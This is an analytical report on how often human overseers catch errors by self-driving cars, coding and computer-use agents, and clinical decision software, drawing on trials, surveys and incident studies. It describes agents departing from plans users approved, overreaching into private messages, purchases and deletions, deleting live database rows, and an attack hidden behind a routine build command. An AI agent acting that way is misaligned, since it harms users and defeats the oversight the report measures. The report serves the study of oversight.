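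The filing's comparison of lane changes is better because the manual group includes only cars with the same hardware whose owners had opted in to Full Self-Driving, which reduces the effect of differences between cars and owners. On highways, the system had eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, and manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. Drivers still chose which lane changes to make themselves, and those presumably included some of the harder ones.

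For anyone judging user oversight, there is a further problem that better controls would not fix. Leaving aside collisions that other road users cause, the collision rate is a product:

collisions per mile = errors per mile × (1 − catch rate) × share of uncaught errors that end in a collision

If every uncaught error ends in a collision, a rate of 0.2 collisions per million miles could come from a system that makes 20 errors per million miles and drivers who catch 99% of them, or from one that makes 0.4 errors and drivers who catch half. The two systems are equally safe today, but if an update doubled the number of errors in each, the maker of the first would have good reason to expect drivers to catch nearly all of the new ones, while drivers of the second would miss half.

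The filing comes closest to separating the car's performance from the driver's in its tests on fixed routes in six European cities, which Tesla designed to be difficult. A test counted as failed if the safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or legal. About 2,270 of 233,000 tests failed, including 7% of those at stop signs and 2.5% of those at traffic lights. Over 611 runs of roughly an hour each, drivers intervened up to four times per run (fewer if one intervention could fail several tests). Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. Trained drivers who expect trouble can evidently supervise this system well, but the tests don't show how well ordinary drivers would do on the same routes.

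### The Reuters criticism and the Dutch approval

In a May 2026 investigation, Reuters criticized the safety statistics that Tesla uses in public in the United States. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up the criticism in a letter to NHTSA, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published in June. They object that Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own fleet with a broader federal category that covers crashes after which a vehicle was towed, and that it compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car. Both choices make the system look better, but they don't affect the rates in the table above, which compare Teslas with other Teslas and use one definition of a collision.

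Two other objections also apply to the European filing. The first is that Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within the last five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Tesla says in the filing that five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control, so that a last-moment takeover does not hide the system's part in a crash. But if the car gets its driver into trouble and she takes control six seconds before the impact, Tesla counts the collision as manual. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the rates for both windows. The senators' second objection is that a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. The letter from Senator Markey's office contains no reply from Tesla.

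Lost reports would distort the comparison only if they were more common for one kind of driving than the other. This is of some concern because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it investigated.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, checked Tesla's figures before approving the system for use in the Netherlands. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its experts assessed whether the data were complete and accurate, reviewed the statistical analysis, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own. These checks make simple miscounting less likely, but the data still reflect the conditions in which drivers chose to use the system.

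RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas have since driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available, "without any relevant incidents". If the system had been on for that whole distance, Tesla's overall North American rate would give about three major collisions. No major collisions would be mildly encouraging, but RDW does not define "relevant", and the word may exclude collisions that somebody else caused.

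### Warnings and glances

The filing also reports that Full Self-Driving made 513 million lane changes in North America between October and December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver about their attention or hands in the preceding seven seconds, and in 0.6% it had prompted them to look at the road. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive.

The small percentage still amounts to 13 million lane changes in two months. More importantly, drivers can be inattentive without crossing the threshold for a warning. The drivers in NHTSA's Autopilot crashes had also met Tesla's criteria for attention, although the company has changed its monitoring since. Warnings also go to people who are paying attention. In Nordhoff's interviews with users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some drivers reported warnings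 to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. So the 2.5% includes some attentive drivers, and the other 97.5% includes an unknown number who were looking ahead but not paying attention.

Tesla's figures on glances are more direct. The company used the cabin camera to check whether drivers looked at a mirror, a side window or the car's screen in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line. With Full Self-Driving, about 92% did. In manual driving, 91% did before lane changes to the left and 81% before lane changes to the right. On this measure, drivers did not look around less when supervising the system.

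The drivers were in Tesla's European engineering vehicles, and customers may behave differently. Tesla writes that demonstration drives with people who are not trained safety drivers gave consistent results, which it submitted in a separate document. But a demonstration drive is short, and the IIHS volunteers had a month to get used to their cars. A glance at the screen also counts as a check, although it may show the driver what the car is about to do without showing whether the lane is free. A driver can also check her mirror, see a motorcycle, and assume that the car has detected it too. Tesla does not report how many of the car's mistaken lane changes drivers stopped, which is the count needed to find out whether they would act.

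### The beta testers of 2021 and 2022

Tesla used a score for past driving to select many of the drivers who got early access to Full Self-Driving in 2021 and 2022, so these early users would be the most useful group to know about. If selection produces better overseers, they should have caught a larger share of the system's errors than later customers did, but no one ever published their catch rate.

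The closest official figure comes from the Autopilot analysis, in which NHTSA attributed 75 of the 956 crashes to the beta version of Full Self-Driving. Fifteen happened before the end of August 2022, and 60, one of them fatal, in the following year. The increase does not show that the later drivers were worse, because the agency gives no mileage for either period and collected the two sets of crashes in different ways. It also does not separate drivers whom Tesla had screened from those it had not.

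The crash count may also be too low. Tesla generally receives crash data automatically only if an airbag or another explosive restraint fires, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. A beta tester's low-speed scrape in a car park could easily have gone unrecorded.

Interviews provide some of the information missing from the crash reports. One driver interviewed in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described a car that braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather. The driver then didn't use the system for about a month. Users remember errors like this in detail but can't report the ones they never noticed.

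## How well users catch the errors of coding and computer-use agents

The user of an agent usually has only text to go on, such as a command awaiting approval, a finished file, or an answer with a summary of how the agent found it. Several research groups have planted errors in such material and counted how many people caught them. Overall catch rates range from about 14% to about 60%.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

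*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports by far the largest of these experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

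The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%, give or take two points. The automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had let through, so adding their refusals to the check would have stopped very few more commands.

Approval fatigue explains some of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may have another cause, because testers who reach 50 prompts may be those who click quickly, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything until it tired, whereas the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. If the testers' figures carry over to customers, users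 would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands even if a company cut its prompts enough to prevent fatigue.

The post doesn't give how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so the 5% is hard to interpret. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, then early in a session they refused dangerous commands nearly six times as often as harmless ones. After 50 prompts, they refused dangerous commands less than twice as often as harmless ones, so they would hardly have been distinguishing between the two.

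The result calls for caution for other reasons too. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. A developer whose own database is at stake may well read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful that customers lack. Anthropic also published the result to justify its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. It does not list the dangerous commands. If only an expert could have recognized them as dangerous, the testers' low score would be due more to a lack of knowledge and less to inattention.

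The post does have some evidence from real work, where users had something to lose. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

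### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article. Yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work.

A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see plans far less often than prompts. Users also tend to have a view on how they want the job done. The 39% is not a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors in the plans, and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind. It does suggest that users who approve commands with little scrutiny still exercise some judgement.

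Reviewing an agent's plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they relied heavily on the plan when judging the finished work. The developers assumed the agent had followed the plan, but agents often don't. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents and found that 11.5% concerned an agent that departed from the expected course, often a plan the user had approved.

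The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly "eyeballed" its log. They preferred to review the result, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, so they could miss silent errors.

### Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often programmers catch silent errors. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks for an imaginary product that handled class bookings, bills and equipment. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, its code failed the supplied checks and included a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent error, which the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own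 examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. (One of the 72 planned attempts had no usable result.) Very few of the misses came from people who did nothing. The researchers traced what happened in each attempt:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
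| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

The billing task shows the difference between a general check and a useful one. The agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but its code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

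At the first step of the chain described earlier, participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in 35 of 71 attempts (49%). They then recognised the error in 30 of those 35 (86%) and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). Those 26 fixes are 37% of all attempts, and two more errors fixed by other routes bring the total to 39%. Most of the loss came at the first step. A company that wants its users to catch more silent errors would gain most by helping them decide what to test, for example by listing the requirements that the existing checks leave out.

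The 39% is an average over six errors, and detection rates varied widely among them. Nine of 12 people caught the ignored refunds. Only one of 12 caught an error in which the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged two classes that were merely back to back. A different set of six errors could easily have produced an average of 20% or 60%.

### Skill, confidence and feedback

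Participants with more programming skill caught more of the silent errors. Beginners caught 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend is plausible, but only six participants rated themselves as beginners and only seven as advanced. The beginners' figure amounts to about two catches in 12 attempts, so one more catch would have raised it to 25%.

People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI did not do measurably better than people who seldom did. Dissanayake and colleagues had only 36 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but their result does not support the idea that heavy users of a product are its best overseers.

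Participants also usually didn't realize when they had missed the error. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. A company therefore learns little about whether users caught an error by asking how confident they are.

Asking users how thoroughly they checked works a little better. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they caught the error. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. Time was a stronger sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes when they recognised an error and 5.8 when they missed one, although some of the extra time must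 have gone on repairing the code.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The catch rate then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants were no more likely to check than before, since more than 90% went beyond the supplied checks in both rounds, but they chose better tests and interpreted the results better. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested there "might be a trap in the questions".

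This is encouraging, because the feedback took almost nothing to provide. But every participant received it, so nobody knows how much they would have improved through practice alone. Participants could also infer from the feedback that the study contained hidden errors. A customer who learns of one mistake in a month of work gets a much weaker hint. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

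Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how often participants caught a silent error after an error they could not overlook. Participants caught 50% (12 of 24) when the silent error came in the next task, but 9.1% (one of 11) when one correct task came in between. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success undoes the effect.

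The idea fits what is known about trust in automation, but the data support it only weakly. The 9.1% comes from six people. If extra care simply wore off, the catch rate should return to its usual level, which was about 39% for silent errors that came before any visible one in the round, not fall to 9%. Harder tasks might have explained the drop, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, so chance is the most likely reason the rate was so low. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

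### People who do not write software

The 113 people in Yan's study worked through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, with no code to read. Eleven of the actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach: calling the airport, looking at the bank account, buying travel insurance for $12, buying a lounge pass for $25, deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

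Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took about eight seconds per action.

In the second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The 44 people in this group knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, and they had far fewer prompts to answer. They still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no improvement on the first group.

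In the third group, 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. This group blocked 39.6% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, that was 20 percentage points (plus or minus 12) less than the group that decided on every action. The difference from the second group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

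The rules failed mainly because people did not use them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved two thirds of these. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through were allowed automatically. The reason these people approved more than the others did is less clear. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the risky cases were already taken care of, but Yan did not test this. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

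### Who decides what counts as overreach

All these percentages depend on Yan's labels. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. No other overreaching action got more than 12 approvals. The call fits the definition of overreach, but it costs nothing and might be useful, and most people would probably welcome it. Leaving it out raises the group's catch rate from about 60% to about 68%.

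The same objection applies to the small purchases. A traveller might want $12 insurance, so a participant who approves it may have chosen it rather than overlooked an error. On this reading, the study may measure how much initiative people like in an assistant.

Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle similar cases. In the group with rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the agent should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may reasonably have changed their minds once they saw the actual case. But disagreement with the researcher about labels can't explain these approvals, because the participants had set the standard themselves.

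A company that measures how often its users catch errors can avoid part of the problem by planting only errors that nobody would want, such as a payment to a stranger. For actions that some users might want, it can ask them afterwards which ones they regret. It should separate the two kinds in its results, because a user who lets the agent phone the airport may still reliably stop it from emptying her bank account.

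### Checking a finished answer

Computer-use agents operate a browser or other programs by clicking and typing. Their users often do something else while the agent works and come back to a finished answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such answers. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used an agent called Magentic-UI.

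In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs and the numbers were small. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

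For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around that list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, stated the assumptions the agent had made, and linked each item to the evidence in the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

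| | Old interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved people time and may have spared them a couple of false alarms, but it did not help them catch more errors. It also seemed to make them more confident when they missed one, though this is uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors per interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks beside the requirements, which appeared whenever the agent's own log recorded an item as done, even if the log was wrong. A rise in confidence would be serious, since a user who feels sure has less reason to look again. A company that tests a new review screen should therefore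 count the errors people catch, as well as asking whether they like the screen or feel informed by it.

### What users say about their own oversight

Surveys and incident reports cover ordinary work that the experiments leave out, though they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. Participants could choose several answers. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they should catch far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the paid testers caught. Either the paid testers were unusually careless, or people overrate their own care. The overconfidence in the coding study makes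 the second explanation easy to believe.

Sometimes reading the prompt carefully would not help, because it doesn't show the harmful action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that misused files. They describe how an agent might ask to run a routine command that builds a program, while a component that an attacker has tampered with reads the user's login key during the build. The prompt shows only the routine command, so an overseer can't tell the bad build from the others and can only approve or refuse them all.

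Zhong and colleagues could tell from some of the same reports whether and when users noticed the harm. Of these users, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% never did. The 83% overstates how often users notice harm at once, because people rarely report losses they haven't discovered. Noticing harm at once also doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the reports that indicated whether the user could recover, 40% of the harm was permanent.

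Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The kinds they rated as more severe were also the ones they rated as harder to notice. If this is also true of real errors, an overall catch rate overstates how well users catch the severe ones. Suppose an agent makes 90 trivial errors, of which users catch 60%, and ten severe errors, of which they catch 20%. The overall catch rate is 56%, but users miss eight of the ten severe errors.

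People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but even if it didn't, the experienced group would contain more people who notice such failures, because those who overlook a failure don't know they have experienced it. The ratings can't separate these two effects.

Websites can also cause errors by steering visitors with pre-ticked boxes or hidden costs. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent as it worked through such pages. Supervision helped to avoid the traps but did not remove the problem. It also added to people's mental load and narrowed their attention, which makes it harder to spot a small box at the edge of the page.

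### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Study | Overseers | Planted error | How common the errors were | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Code that passes its checks and is wrong | Two of six tasks, plus two with visible errors | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | A wrong answer | Four of eight answers | 54% |
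| Yan, a prompt for every action | 34 people outside software | Overreach | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% |

Testers caught the clearly dangerous command least often, probably because they did not read the prompt. The command should be easier to recognise than a misplaced "or equal to", so the difficulty of the error does not explain this order.

They had little reason to read it because the prompts interrupted their coding. In Yan's study, by contrast, the participants' only task was to decide about prompts. The participants who judged the aquarium passes and similar answers were explicitly asked whether the result was correct, and spent about four minutes on that question.

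The testers also met only one dangerous command, among possibly dozens of harmless ones. When errors are rarer, fewer refusals are justified, as a calculation with Yan's figures illustrates. With a catch rate of 59.6%, a false-alarm rate of 5.9% and seven bad actions in 18, about 87% of a user's refusals are justified. If only one action in 100 is bad and both rates stay the same, about 9% of her refusals are justified. The other 91% stop the agent from doing something she wanted. A user who finds that her refusals are nearly always wrong will sensibly refuse less, and her catch rate will fall along with her false-alarm rate. Even a fully alert user would have this incentive, and approval fatigue makes the problem worse.

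If a company relies on permission prompts that users answer during other work, and errors are rare, 13.6% is the closest available estimate of how often users will catch them. If it relies on users to review finished work, 39% and 54% are closer, but both are probably too high for everyday use, because the participants met errors in at least half of their tasks and a customer of a good agent may go weeks without one. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the gap between the figures each one explains.

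On the other hand, users could read more carefully when the work is their own. None of the participants in these experiments had their own work or money at risk, and one programmer in the study of silent errors admitted making less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". A company can find out how much, if at all, ownership improves checking only by testing its own customers on their own work.

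## How well clinicians catch wrong advice from decision support

Physicians are the most strictly selected of the overseers considered so far. They have completed medical school, passed examinations and obtained a licence, which is far more than a seller of cars or coding agents could ask of its customers. Yet in most experiments they have missed between a third and four fifths of the wrong advice they received, which suggests that knowing the task well is not enough to make someone a good overseer.

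### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

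Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physician could consult or ignore. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the top diagnosis and the next steps.

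| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic accuracy (overall score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If these averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, they understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the raw gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses comes entirely from the other three, where it must be about 29 points. The second group would then have been right about 62% of the time on those three cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the gap among those who consulted it would be about 41 points. These estimates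 are rough because the trial was not designed to measure how often physicians catch wrong advice.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the result doesn't measure what training adds, because everyone in the trial had taken the course. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

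A physician who makes the same mistake as the software may have made it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and saw live suggestions from an AI assistant in 140 of them. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the physician anything.

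When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the physician could see its output and in 19 of 47 (40%) if not. The difference could be due to chance. The published counts also imply that physicians who could not see the output put the correct diagnosis first in about 64% of the cases the assistant got right, but in only about 30% of those it got wrong. Overseers are therefore often least able to correct the software in the cases it gets wrong.

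Physicians still did better with the assistant, placing the correct diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. However, the comparison gave the assistant an advantage because physicians working alone could not look anything up. One author is also affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

### What experience adds

A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, gives the clearest comparison of clinicians by experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

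| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a selection test with only good advice would have shown little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These rates may not apply in a clinic, where a patient's health depends on the rating and software is wrong in far fewer than 30% of cases.

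Clinicians who diagnose autism show a smaller gap. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. Some of that gap may again come from cases that are hard for everyone. Physicians also defer to human experts. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

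Some clinicians recognise an error and follow the advice anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, who are physicians still training in a specialty, on breast images. Even when they had put the image in the correct category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases. They failed at the last of the three steps of noticing, recognising and acting, even though they were under no time pressure.

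Skills gained through experience can also fade, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies they performed without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection software, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and three months is too short to tell whether it lasts. If the decline is real, experienced clinicians may now be worse at checking the software than their years of experience suggest.

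### Cancers that the software does not flag

Radiologists can disagree with a wrong rating they see, but nothing on the screen prompts them to look again if the software overlooks a tumour. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then reassessed them at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas.

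The system had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. The median reader found 71% of those 14 without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases.

In 14 other cases, the system had flagged healthy women. Readers cleared 39% of them with AI and 21% without it. The AI may not have caused this improvement or the missed cancers, because every reader used it in the second round. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by then, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. Sánchez notes that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which counts against that explanation, but ten readers are too few to rule it out.

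According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false flag. They also advise against adding flags, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more flags and 25 seconds on cases with none. Vendors will find it hard to do both without a better model, because lowering the threshold for a flag finds more cancers but also flags more healthy tissue.

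### Correct warnings and good advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also dismiss correct warnings, and frequent false alarms help explain why. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so across 38,455 hospital stays, in a study that Sánchez summarises, only 12% of its alerts concerned patients with sepsis. A clinician who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time but would have missed every true warning. The model also failed to flag two thirds of sepsis cases, so even clinicians who followed up every alert would have had to find most cases themselves.

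Software that warns prescribers about dangerous drug combinations creates the same habit if most of its warnings concern risks the prescriber has already considered. Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override these warnings, but the override rate doesn't show whether the dismissed warnings were right. The acceptance rate for permission prompts has the same defect. A high override rate may reflect alert fatigue or a badly tuned system, and a rate near zero may reflect blind acceptance or accurate software. Sánchez therefore suggests studying override rates alongside clinical audits and never judging performance by override rates alone.

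Physicians have failed to benefit from good diagnostic advice too. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual references (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, but the comparison doesn't prove it. They wrote their own prompts, so they may have received worse answers than the researchers got from GPT-4 with a refined prompt.

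As advice improves, wrongly rejecting it causes a larger share of the harm. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and a physician catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. If she makes the correct decision whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, and a wrong decision whenever she rejects a correct one, she fixes two or three errors and introduces almost five, so her patients would do better if she accepted every recommendation. If 20 of the recommendations were wrong and both rates stayed the same, her review would prevent ten errors and introduce four.

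### Telling physicians which advice to check

After its first trial, the Pakistani group tried to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted, clinically significant errors. According to ClinicalTrialsFinder, the registered entry requirement was at least ten hours of training, half the earlier trial's minimum.

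One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a reliability rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, plus or minus about six.

This arrangement adds a second automated check to direct the physician's attention. The physician still decides, but she can spend most of her time on the cases with a poor rating. Physicians were randomly assigned to see the cues, so the improvement came from the product's design. The trial doesn't show how much each cue contributed.

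The check probably performed better on these planted errors than it would on natural ones. The researchers inserted the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A natural error may come from a misleading case, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one, and the same case could mislead all four models. The physician would then see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis, and might review it less carefully than if she had seen no light. A vendor should test the check on errors that its own model made.

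### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading, in which two radiologists assess each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. The Lancet published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and that both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be chance. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

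MASAI also cut the number of readings by 44%. Standard practice is two readings per woman, so the number for every 100 women fell from 200 to 112. If at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, about 88 of the 100 women had one reader and 12 had two, so the software had replaced most of the second readers.

A clinician with a veto has to work out whether the conclusion she is given is wrong. In MASAI, the radiologist still examined the images for cancer herself, and the software could point out places she might have missed. She can check a flagged spot quickly by looking at it, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez proposes that this difference explains why AI has helped clinicians find cancers and bowel growths but did not measurably improve diagnostic reasoning in the GPT-4 trial. No trial has tested this explanation.

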